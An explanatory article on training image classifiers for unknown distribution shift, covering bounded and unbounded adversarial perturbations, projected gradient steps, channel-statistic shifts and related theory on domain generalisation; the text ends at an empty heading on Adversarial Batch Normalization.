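# Unbounded adversarial feature shifts: training models for unknown distribution shift with projected gradient steps

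## Background: distribution shift and adversarial training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. A model that is accurate on its training data can fail badly on the new data, and its builders often cannot predict what the new data will look like. Adversarial training comes from research on the security of machine-learning models. During training, a search procedure called the "adversary" alters each example to increase the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered example. Security researchers allow the adversary to make only slight changes. Some methods for domain generalisation, the problem of preparing a model for kinds of data that nobody can collect in advance, use the same kind of search but allow much larger changes. Many of these methods alter a network's internal representation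 of an image rather than its pixels.

### Source and target domains

Suppose a classifier learns from photographs to recognize dogs, horses, guitars and a few other classes, and its users then give it pencil sketches. The photographs are its source domain and the sketches are its target domain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Domain Generalization*, define a domain as a joint distribution $P_{XY}$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which describes how often each picture appears with each label. A distribution shift exists whenever the source and target distributions differ. In the sketch example, the pictures change but the labels keep their meaning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, likewise start from the idea that a dog is still a dog however an artist depicts it, and that a good model should share that knowledge across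 styles.

Even a shift that doesn't look drastic can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier trained on the photo collection Caltech101 recognised people in that collection with 99.6% accuracy, but in another collection, LabelMe, with only 11.8%. Li and colleagues point out that deep networks later closed much of the gap between photo collections, which is why they looked for harder shifts.

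Domain adaptation lets the engineers adjust the classifier before deployment using some sketches, even unlabelled ones. Domain generalisation allows no data from the target domain, so the model must be used there unchanged. The first formal treatment of domain generalisation, by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, grew out of sorting cells in patients' blood samples, where each new patient is in effect a new domain and nobody can collect that patient's data in advance.

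Most research assumes several source domains, so that training can favour patterns which hold in all of them, but the single-source version has only one. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* that a training procedure with only photographs can neither align itself with the target nor calibrate against it. It also has no second style to compare with the first. One option is to create variety by altering the source images, and an adversary is useful for this.

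### The test sets

Researchers in this field usually train a model on one or more domains, then measure its accuracy on the held-out domains without further adjustment.

PACS, which Li and colleagues assembled, has 9,991 images in seven classes and is named after its four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). In single-source experiments, a model trains on one domain and is tested on the other three. *Causality-inspired Latent Feature Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization* (2024) follows this protocol and a common one for digit datasets, in which the model trains on the first 10,000 images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and is tested on four other collections. MNIST-M blends patches of colour into MNIST's digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, SYN is synthetic, and USPS is a second handwritten set.

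Three further sets derive from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as snow, frost, fog and altered contrast. (CIFAR10-C does the same to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity.) ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of drawings from the ImageNet classes. Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs repainted by a style-transfer program in the style of various paintings, which keeps the outlines but removes most of the original texture.

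DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is a testing framework that runs many methods under the same conditions on PACS and several other data sets. These include VLCS, which draws on four photo collections; OfficeHome, which has 65 classes in four styles; Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four locations; and DomainNet, the largest, which has 586,575 images in six styles. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still reports results on all five. Zhou and colleagues relay a finding from DomainBed that, given larger networks and a thorough search over training settings, ordinary training often does about as well as methods designed for domain generalisation. A lead of a point or two over a lightly tuned baseline therefore deserves little trust.

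Foundation models have also made the benchmarks dated. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) observes that these models, which are pretrained on large, varied datasets, already do well on tests like DomainNet without task-specific training. Sketches, for example, are hardly an unseen domain for a model that has probably been trained on millions of them. Results from networks pretrained only on ImageNet may therefore not apply to foundation models.

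### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $x$ for an input such as an image, and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, in practice the training set. This average gives little or no weight to inputs that $\mathcal{D}$ rarely or never produces, so a model can reach a very low average loss while misclassifying inputs very close to its training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy. When they moved every test image one step in the direction that raised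 the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

Their remedy was to put the search for such changes inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\delta$ is a perturbation, a list of numbers, one to add to each pixel value. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures its size. Mądry and colleagues mostly use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Before training, the researcher fixes the radius $\epsilon$ (epsilon), the largest size permitted. The images that permitted perturbations can produce form the norm ball around $x$. In the inner part of the formula, the adversary looks for the permitted $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss on each example. In the outer part, training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. This is bounded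 adversarial training, which reduces to ordinary training when $\epsilon$ is zero.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and then brings the result back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the ball:

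$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its signs, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. The method is called descent, although its steps increase the loss, because they descend the loss's negative. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists two constraints that the projection enforces, the norm bound and the range of valid pixel values. The pixel range, from black to white, still applies when a method drops the norm bound.

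On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR10, with values from 0 to 255, they set $\epsilon$ to 8 and took seven steps of 2. The steps could move a pixel by a total of 0.4 on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR10, both more than $\epsilon$, so the ball does confine the search. The training worked well on MNIST, where the network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack in their tests. The CIFAR10 network classified 45.8% correctly against 20 steps of PGD, and 87.3% when the images were unaltered.

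### Why epsilon is small

In the min-max formula, $x$ changes to $x+\delta$ while the label $y$ stays the same. If $y$ is "dog", the model must still answer "dog" after the perturbation, which is reasonable only if the picture still shows a dog. The formula has no term to ensure this, so the radius is kept small instead. *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states the usual rule, which is to permit only perturbations that are unlikely to change the class a human would assign. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) require the perturbation to be imperceptible and use a radius of 2 on the 0–255 scale. The radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues use on MNIST is nearly a third of the full range, so the perturbation is not strictly imperceptible, but a white digit on a black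 background is still recognizable.

The radius also suits the threat, because someone who alters an image to fool a classifier usually wants the change to go unnoticed. A defence against invisible changes therefore covers the most important case.

A change in weather need not keep each pixel within a small radius of its original value. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, contrast two pairs of pictures. In one, an adversary has altered a photograph of a panda, and the two versions look identical. The other shows a street on a clear day and again in snow. The difference is obvious, but the traffic sign in the scene still means the same thing. For example, if snow raises the brightness of a patch of dark road from 60 to 230 out of 255, the change of 170 is about twenty times the radius of 8 used for CIFAR10. A different camera can alter the colours across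 the whole frame, and a sketch of a dog has blank paper where a photograph would have grass.

The obvious fix, enlarging $\epsilon$ until the ball includes snow, would also let in images that no longer fit their label. Any image can be written as $x+\delta$ if $\delta$ may be large enough, so some ball around the street in sunshine does contain the street in snow. But Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey, and the patch of road has already changed by two thirds of the range. Training with a ball that large would require the model to label a grey rectangle "dog" whenever the original image showed a dog. Pixel distance is a safe guide to whether a label still fits only over short distances, and over long ones it provides almost no information.

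Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether bounded training indirectly helps in new domains by teaching a network to ignore small changes and so rely on more robust cues. They found no such benefit in target-domain accuracy. *Feature-based Style Randomization for Domain Generalization* (2021) distinguishes adversarial training, which deals with imperceptible attacks, from domain generalisation, which needs models that resist larger perturbations.

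### Features, channels and style

An alternative to moving pixels is to move what the network computes from them. An image classifier of the common convolutional type passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer produces intermediate representations, or features. At a given layer they form a stack of grids. Each grid is a channel, and its values record how strongly some learned pattern, perhaps a diagonal edge or a patch of fur, is present at each place in the image. Write $f_c(i,j)$ for the value of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Its mean and standard deviation are

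$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_c(i,j), \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(f_c(i,j)-\mu_c\big)^2}$$

The feature statistics are two numbers per channel. Some methods compute them separately for each image, and others compute them over a whole batch.

Averaging over the grid discards position. What remains is how much of a pattern the image contains and how unevenly it is spread, and this is close to what people mean by style. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) gives the example of a channel that responds to brushstrokes of a certain kind: a painting full of such strokes produces a high mean in that channel, wherever on the canvas the strokes lie. The method of that paper, AdaIN, turns the observation into a tool. In nearly the notation of *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* (2024), with $f$ for the features of a content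 image and $g$ for those of a style image, it computes

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(f,g) = \sigma(g)\,\frac{f-\mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \mu(g)$$

The fraction removes each channel's mean and standard deviation but keeps its spatial arrangement. The remaining terms replace them with those of the style image. A decoder, a network that turns features back into pixels, then produces the content of the first image in the style of the second. This works for arbitrary pairs of images, which is good evidence that each channel's mean and standard deviation capture much of the difference between a photograph and a painting.

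An adversary can also choose the feature statistics. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) applies PGD steps to the batch statistics inside a network, and images decoded from the shifted features differ from the originals in colour, texture and edges. Changing these statistics only rescales each channel and adds a constant, so it cannot move anything from one place in the grid to another. This helps keep the label valid, but it also means that a perturbation at that layer cannot produce a change of viewpoint or the enlarged head of a cartoon figure.

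### What "unbounded" means

Robey and colleagues describe changes of lighting and weather as "unbounded shifts in the data-distribution". An unbounded adversarial shift is one that is not confined to a small norm ball fixed in advance, though something else still limits its size. Some methods use a penalty that outweighs the loss gained by moving further, or a range of valid transformations, such as rotations up to a certain angle. Others rely on a clip much looser than the usual norm ball, or on the step budget, which is the number of steps times the length of each. If Mądry and colleagues had left the norm bound out of their MNIST search, 40 steps of 0.01 could still have moved no pixel more than 0.4 from its starting value.

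## Why the size of the shift is not fixed in advance

Security research can justify a small radius because attackers want their changes to go unnoticed, but shifts caused by snowfall or a new camera have no comparable limit. Researchers who leave the size of the shift open give three reasons: nobody knows beforehand how far away the target domain is, pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed, and some channels and images can tolerate larger shifts than others. These are good reasons to give up a single small radius in pixel space, but much weaker reasons to have no limit at all.

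### The distance to the target domain

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a worst case over whole distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the source distribution, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\rho$ (rho) is the largest distance the adversary may move from $P_0$. Choosing $\rho$ is difficult. One example is a robot that has to label every part of a camera image. Each robot, environment and camera setup produces a different target distribution, and the engineers can identify these only after they have trained and deployed the model. They could compare several values of $\rho$ on a few target images, but domain generalisation does not allow them to use target data. Held-out source images are a poor substitute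 because they contain no shift, so choosing $\rho$ with them tends to give a value near zero.

This argument doesn't show that a method can avoid choosing the size of the shift. Volpi and colleagues replace $\rho$ with a penalty weight, which someone must also choose, and they hedge by training several models with different weights. It is more useful to ask whether a radius that is too small does more harm than one that is too large.

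A toy regression problem, meant only as an illustration, lets us compare the two. Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first feature, $x_1$, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The second, $x_2$, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 0.1 plus a domain shift $s$, a constant that is zero in the source domain. So $x_2$ is the better feature at home and the only one that can move. For a prediction $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with independent noise terms, the mean squared error is

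$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2\,(0.1+s^2)$$

If the adversary may choose any $s$ with $|s|\le\rho$, the worst case is $|s|=\rho$, which adds $\rho^2$ to the noise variance of $x_2$. The best weights are then $w_1=1/(2+q)$ and $w_2=q/(2+q)$, where $q=1/(0.1+\rho^2)$.

| Allowed shift in training | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Error at $s=0$ | Error at $s=1$ | Error at $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=0$ | (0.083, 0.833) | 0.083 | 0.778 | 6.33 |
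| $\rho=1$ | (0.344, 0.313) | 0.246 | 0.344 | 1.13 |
| $\rho\to\infty$ | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As $\rho$ grows, weight moves from the precise feature to the stable one. With no bound, the model gives $x_2$ no weight, so its error is 0.5 for every shift. This is six times the ordinary model's error when there is no shift, but at $s=3$ both of the other models have a larger error than a rule that always predicts 0, whose error is 1.

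Underestimating the shift increases the error by an amount that grows with the square of $s$, while overestimating it can never push the error above 0.5. A researcher who fears the worst case should therefore overestimate the shift, but this does not always give the lowest average error. If one deployment in fifteen has $s=3$ and the rest have no shift, the ordinary model and the unbounded one both have an average error of 0.5. The model trained for $\rho=1$ has a lower average error, about 0.3, even though $\rho=1$ matches neither case.

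### Shift interventions

Statisticians have a theory of this trade-off for linear models. It describes the data by a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes plus noise. A shift intervention adds some amount to one variable and lets the change spread to everything that depends on it. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data also record an "anchor" $A$, a variable that influences the system from outside, such as the laboratory batch or the location of a measurement. They fit the coefficients $b$ by minimising

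$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\mathsf T}b))^2\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\mathsf T}b))^2\big]$$

The operator $P_A$ picks out the part of the prediction error that is a linear function of the anchor, and $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ gives the rest. The weight $\kappa$ ($\gamma$ in their paper) sets how heavily the loss penalizes the part that varies with the anchor. At $\kappa=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary least squares loss. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which uses only the variation in $X$ that comes from the anchor. If the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$ and is unrelated to the hidden causes, that estimate is the true causal coefficient.

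By the main theorem, the penalised error on the training data equals the largest error over a set of shifts whose permitted strength grows with $\kappa$. Least squares is therefore optimal for small shifts, about as strong as those the anchor produced in training, and the instrumental-variable solution is optimal for arbitrarily strong ones. The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data.

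In one example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable raises both $X$ and $Y$. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but least squares gives about 1.66 because $X$ also carries information about the hidden variable. Their equations imply that the causal coefficient has an error of 5 under any shift of $X$. Least squares has an error of 3.2 with no shift and 7.2 at a shift of 3. Anchor regression with $\kappa=5$, which is optimal for shifts up to about 2.24, has errors of 4.0 and 4.8 at the same two points, and its error exceeds that of the causal coefficient only beyond a shift of about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the unbounded solution can be "unnecessarily conservative", and they recommend a method between that solution and least squares.

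*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) gives a better reason for dropping the bound. It compares worst-case solutions with the causal function, which predicts $Y$ from its observed direct causes alone. For linear models, it proves that the causal function is the only worst-case solution if the interventions create unbounded variability in $X$ in every direction. Under bounded interventions another function may do better, but choosing it depends on knowing the interventions. Its worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's if every test intervention belongs to the set the researcher planned for, but can be higher if the test interventions go outside that set, even in a linear model. The toy model trained for $\rho=1$ fails in much the same way at $s=3$, where its error is 1.13, compared with 0.5 for the model that ignores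 $x_2$.

In these results, "unbounded" describes only interventions on the inputs (or on the anchor), and the rule that produces $Y$ from its causes stays the same. The true causal coefficient protects against arbitrarily large interventions of this kind, but when Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead shifted the hidden variable in a similar example, it did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

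The theory is also hard to carry over to deep networks, because two networks can agree on every training photograph and still disagree about a street in snow, whereas a linear function that is right on training data that vary in all directions is right everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues show that when interventions take the inputs outside the training range and the class of functions is flexible, generalisation requires an assumption that ties a function's values outside the range to those inside. Their method assumes that the function continues in a straight line, and nobody has a guarantee comparable to theirs for an image classifier.

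A single source domain usually has no anchor either. We cannot tell from the toy training data, where $s$ is always zero, that $x_2$ will move and $x_1$ will not. In adversarial training, the researcher has to supply that knowledge by deciding what the adversary may alter. The adversary is also stronger than the one in the theory. In the toy problem, $s$ is one number for a whole domain, whereas adversarial training usually searches for a separate shift for each image and can exploit that image's particular noise. The worst-case loss then increases by more than the $\rho^2$ in the theory.

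Christiansen and colleagues regard data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, as a way to widen the range of training inputs so that the model has to extrapolate less. An adversary's shifted examples can also widen this range, but only in the directions that the search explores.

### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a researcher who knew the size of the coming shift would need a unit to express it in, and pixel values are a bad one. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that optimise simulated fog, the intensity and direction of snowflakes, textured noise, or the coefficients of a JPEG-compressed image, and another that warps the picture. Each attack has its own size parameter, and the numbers aren't comparable. They trained one model against the maximum norm at size 32 and another against the textured noise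 at size 1600, and they had to calibrate the range for each attack separately by checking when models failed or people became confused. A heavier distortion also isn't always harder to classify. When they optimised the snow to fool a classifier, the flakes became fainter but caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

In the same experiments, Kang and colleagues tested the effect of a larger pixel ball by training networks on 100 ImageNet classes with maximum-norm radii from 1 to 32, on the 0–255 scale. They then scored each network on six kinds of attack not used in its training. A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained specifically against those attacks.

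| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the trained kind of attack | Score on six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small ball helps a good deal against other kinds of attack. Beyond a radius of 8, the network gets worse against those attacks, though it keeps improving for a while against the one it trained on. The shape of the ball also matters. With the Euclidean norm, which limits the total change to the image but lets a few pixels change a lot, the score on other attacks rose to 50.7 and barely moved when the researchers doubled the radius again. These are deliberate attacks rather than natural domains, so the result supports the argument about domain shift only indirectly.

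Volpi and colleagues address the problem of units by measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. Adding colour to a grey image changes many pixels by large amounts, but it may leave the features close to where they were. Feature distance seems a better unit than pixel distance, but it depends on the training data. If a network has learned its features only from photographs, a small feature distance may not correspond to a small change in a sketch.

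### Channels and images that can bear more

Even with a good unit, the same limit may not suit every coordinate. Suppose the mean of one channel varies by about 0.1 from photograph to photograph and the mean of another by about 5. A shift of 1 is far outside the first channel's normal range but hardly noticeable in the second. If both channels have the same radius, the adversary either distorts the first beyond recognition or barely changes the second.

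Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual constraint $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$ with

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If $\Omega$ has entries only on its diagonal, feature $i$ can move by at most $\epsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. A fuller matrix, computed from the covariance of the data, also makes it expensive to break a correlation. In credit applications, for example, the number of dependents tends to go with age, and an adversary who changes one without the other produces an applicant who is unlikely to exist.

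The researchers compared the two kinds of constraint at roughly equal average perturbation size, so any gain comes from the shape of the allowed set. On a PDF malware task, training with uniform perturbations stopped 87.4% of attacks, while training with covariance-based ones stopped 92.9% and was slightly more accurate on unaltered files. The gap was larger on a Twitter spam task, where the defence against a one-step gradient attack at an average perturbation size of 1 succeeded 33% of the time with uniform perturbations and 80% with non-uniform ones. On Windows malware, the researchers also tried a mask that let the adversary alter only the features that real attackers can change. A matrix computed from the covariance of harmless files performed nearly as well as that mask at most perturbation sizes and did not need an expert to specify it.

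The results from Erdemir and colleagues are strong evidence against a uniform radius, but they come from experiments with deliberate attacks on tables of measured quantities. The experiments did not test image channels or new domains, and they kept the total budget fixed.

The suitable radius also differs between images. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, show a CIFAR10 picture of a bird whose ball of radius 8 contains pictures of deer. A model that labels everything in that ball "bird" must get those deer wrong. Another picture, of an unmistakable deer, remains a deer under changes well beyond 8. Their method therefore stores a radius for each training image and revises it on every pass through the data. The radius increases slightly if the model still classifies the image correctly after a PGD attack at a slightly larger radius, and decreases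 slightly if an attack at the current radius succeeds. On CIFAR10, training begins with about ten passes at a common radius, because an untrained model's predictions are random and would drive all the radii towards zero.

On CIFAR10, with the smaller of two networks, using individual radii instead of a fixed radius raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, but lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. Accuracy on corrupted images, which are closer to a change of domain, rose from 73.7% to 78.8%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, individual radii did better than a fixed radius but worse than ordinary training. The normalised corruption error, where lower is better, was 95.5 for fixed-radius training, 85.2 for individual radii and 76.7 for ordinary training, so individual radii removed about half of the error that fixed-radius training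 had added.

Some of the improvement may also come from smaller radii. On ImageNet, the adaptive model did better than the fixed one against weak attacks and much worse against strong ones (22.7% against 35.8% at size 16), as one would expect if most of its radii had shrunk. On CIFAR10, Balaji and colleagues got even better results on corruptions (81.1%) when they left out the initial phase at a common radius, and that version was less robust to attacks.

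Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, derive each example's radius from its margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

Lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation provably lengthens the margin, so training pushes the boundary away from each example, starting from the boundary's current position. To find this perturbation, the method runs PGD at an initial size and then searches along the direction PGD found. The search lengthens the perturbation if the attack failed and shortens it if the attack succeeded, until it reaches the point where the model's answer changes. The perturbation size is still bounded, because the search has a maximum length and training stops enlarging a margin at a preset value.

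Ding and colleagues report that max-margin training matches the best fixed-radius models without careful tuning of $\epsilon$. But a later paper, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), reports that max-margin training was no more robust than standard adversarial training against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

Both methods use the model's own boundary to decide how far an image may move, which is a limitation for domain generalisation. An image may still clearly show a bird when the model stops recognising one, and a model could learn most about a new domain from such images. Balaji and colleagues found that images with small radii often looked ambiguous to people, so the model's boundary is some guide to the true one. But methods that stop near the first error will rarely produce anything as different from the original image as a sketch.

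### An adversary with no limit and no structure

In the toy problem, the unbounded model keeps its error at 0.5 only because the adversary cannot shift $x_1$. If both features can shift without limit, neither gives reliable evidence of the label, so the best weights are (0, 0). The model then always predicts 0, which is perfectly stable but useless, with an error of 1. The theorem from Christiansen and colleagues gives the same result. Neither feature causes $Y$, so the causal function is a constant, and it is the only worst-case solution under unbounded shifts in every direction.

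An image classifier also cannot generalize if the adversary can turn every picture grey and keep its label. Christiansen and colleagues make the general point that "generalization becomes impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary". So a method that removes the norm bound needs some other restriction to protect at least one informative part of the image from the adversary.

That restriction can apply to the kind of change rather than its size. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) describes a shift by a class of transformations that leave labels unchanged, such as rotations, and minimises the worst error over the class. A rotation by 90 degrees can change nearly every pixel and still be allowed. The number of training examples the method needs depends on the complexity of the classifiers combined with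 the transformations. If the transformations are linear, as rotations, translations and masks are, and the classifiers start with an unrestricted linear map, this combined complexity is no greater than that of the classifiers alone. For other classes of transformations, it can be arbitrarily large even when the classifiers are very simple.

These guarantees compare the trained model's worst-case error with the lowest worst-case error that any classifier of the chosen type could achieve. If the class of shifts includes a mask that covers the whole picture, that lowest error is no better than guessing, and the theorem still holds even though the resulting model is useless.

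## How projected gradient steps find a feature shift

Restricting the adversary to channel statistics is one way to protect information that large pixel perturbations could destroy. The adversary uses the same projected gradient steps as in pixel-level training, but applies them to these statistics partway through the network. In Adversarial Batch Normalization, the main example below, the number and size of the steps limit the shift more than the stated bound does.

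### The inner loop

Split a classifier into early layers, which turn a batch of images into features $f$, and later layers, which turn the features into predictions. Let $\delta$ be the list of numbers that the adversary controls, and let $T_\delta(f)$ be the features after the shift. One round of training then runs as follows:

1. The early layers compute $f$, and the search sets $\delta$ to the value that leaves $f$ unchanged.
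2. The later layers process $T_\delta(f)$, and the program computes the loss against the original labels.
3. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer, shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of $\delta$.
4. The search moves $\delta$ a short way in a direction that raises the loss.
5. If $\delta$ has left the allowed set, projection returns it to the nearest allowed point.
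6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat a preset number of times.
7. The program keeps the final $\delta$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the shifted features.

Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} + v^{t}\big)$$

where $v^t$ is the step and $\Pi$ the projection. The features $f$ do not depend on $\delta$, so the early layers run only once per batch and the repeated passes go through the later layers alone.

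The model update in step 7 treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the most damaging shift depends on $\theta$. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising $\delta$. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, point out that the theorem does not strictly apply, because a few gradient steps do not find the exact maximum. Adversarial training still works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

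### Signed and raw gradient steps

The simplest step is the gradient multiplied by a constant. According to Maini and colleagues, gradients at the unaltered example are usually too small for this to make efficient progress. One reason is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the model's final scores is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, no entry of that gradient is larger than 0.001 in magnitude.

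Most attacks therefore fix the length of the step and use the gradient only for its direction. For a step length $\alpha$, they choose

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|\le\alpha} \; v^{\mathsf T}\nabla_\delta L$$

which is the step that would raise the loss most if the loss were a straight line. With the maximum norm, the solution is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L)$, so every coordinate moves by exactly $\alpha$. With the Euclidean norm, the solution is the gradient rescaled to length $\alpha$.

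For example, suppose $\delta$ has two entries and the gradient is $(0.003, -0.00001)$. A raw step with a multiplier of 1 moves $\delta$ by exactly the gradient. A Euclidean step of length 0.2 moves it by about $(0.2, -0.0007)$, and a signed step of 0.2 moves it by $(0.2, -0.2)$.

With signed steps, the step budget limits how far each coordinate can move. Raw steps have no such limit, because their length depends on gradients that nobody knows in advance. But in the example, signed steps move the second entry as far as the first, even though the second affects the loss 300 times less. This does little harm in a small pixel ball, but a large signed step can badly distort a feature channel while barely increasing the loss.

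The choice of step can matter even when the allowed set stays the same. Maini and colleagues trained networks to withstand perturbations from three norm balls of different shapes. At every iteration, their method tries one step for each ball and keeps whichever raises the loss most, while simpler methods run a separate search in each ball and combine the results. Their CIFAR10 network classified 47.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%.

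### What projection does

Projection onto a maximum-norm ball clips each coordinate separately, so a coordinate that has moved too far returns to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ and the rest stay the same. Projection onto a Euclidean ball shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor, which preserves its direction.

When the adversary controls the parameters of a transformation, the allowed set is often a box with a separate interval for each parameter. Suppose a search may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and multiply its brightness by anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If a step gives a rotation of 34 degrees and a brightness factor of 1.2, projection returns the angle to 30 and leaves the brightness factor unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as for a maximum-norm ball, but here a person can check whether images transformed within the limits still match their labels.

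If every value is allowed, the nearest allowed point is always the current one, so projection changes nothing and the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues call this version of their attack "unbounded" in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021). The attack looks for a single perturbation that makes a classifier mistake most images of one class, such as ostriches, for another chosen class, such as German shepherds. Its steps fall between signed and raw gradient steps. Each step uses a running average of past gradients, scales down the change to pixels whose gradients are large or erratic, and rescales the result so that its largest entry is 1.

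Even without the norm bound, the program clips the altered images to the valid pixel range and stops once the attack fools a preset share of them. In one experiment, Akhtar and colleagues let the unbounded search run until it fooled a classifier on 95% of the training images. The Euclidean length of the perturbations, averaged over three runs, ranged from about 3,590 to 7,450 depending on the pair of classes, while their bounded attacks had a limit of 4,500. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that range corresponds to a typical change of about 9 to 19 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and the limit corresponds to about 12. The stopping rule kept the unbounded perturbations fairly close in size to the bounded ones.

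Akhtar and colleagues use the unbounded perturbations to study what a classifier has learned, not to train a model. When they let the search reach a 100% success rate, the perturbations contained patterns that resembled visible features of the target class. These patterns help explain the model, but they are a concern for training because once an image has acquired features of another class, its old label may no longer be correct. The comparison with training isn't exact, since their search targets one wrong class across many images, whereas adversarial training usually only raises the loss on the correct class.

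### Adversarial Batch Normalization

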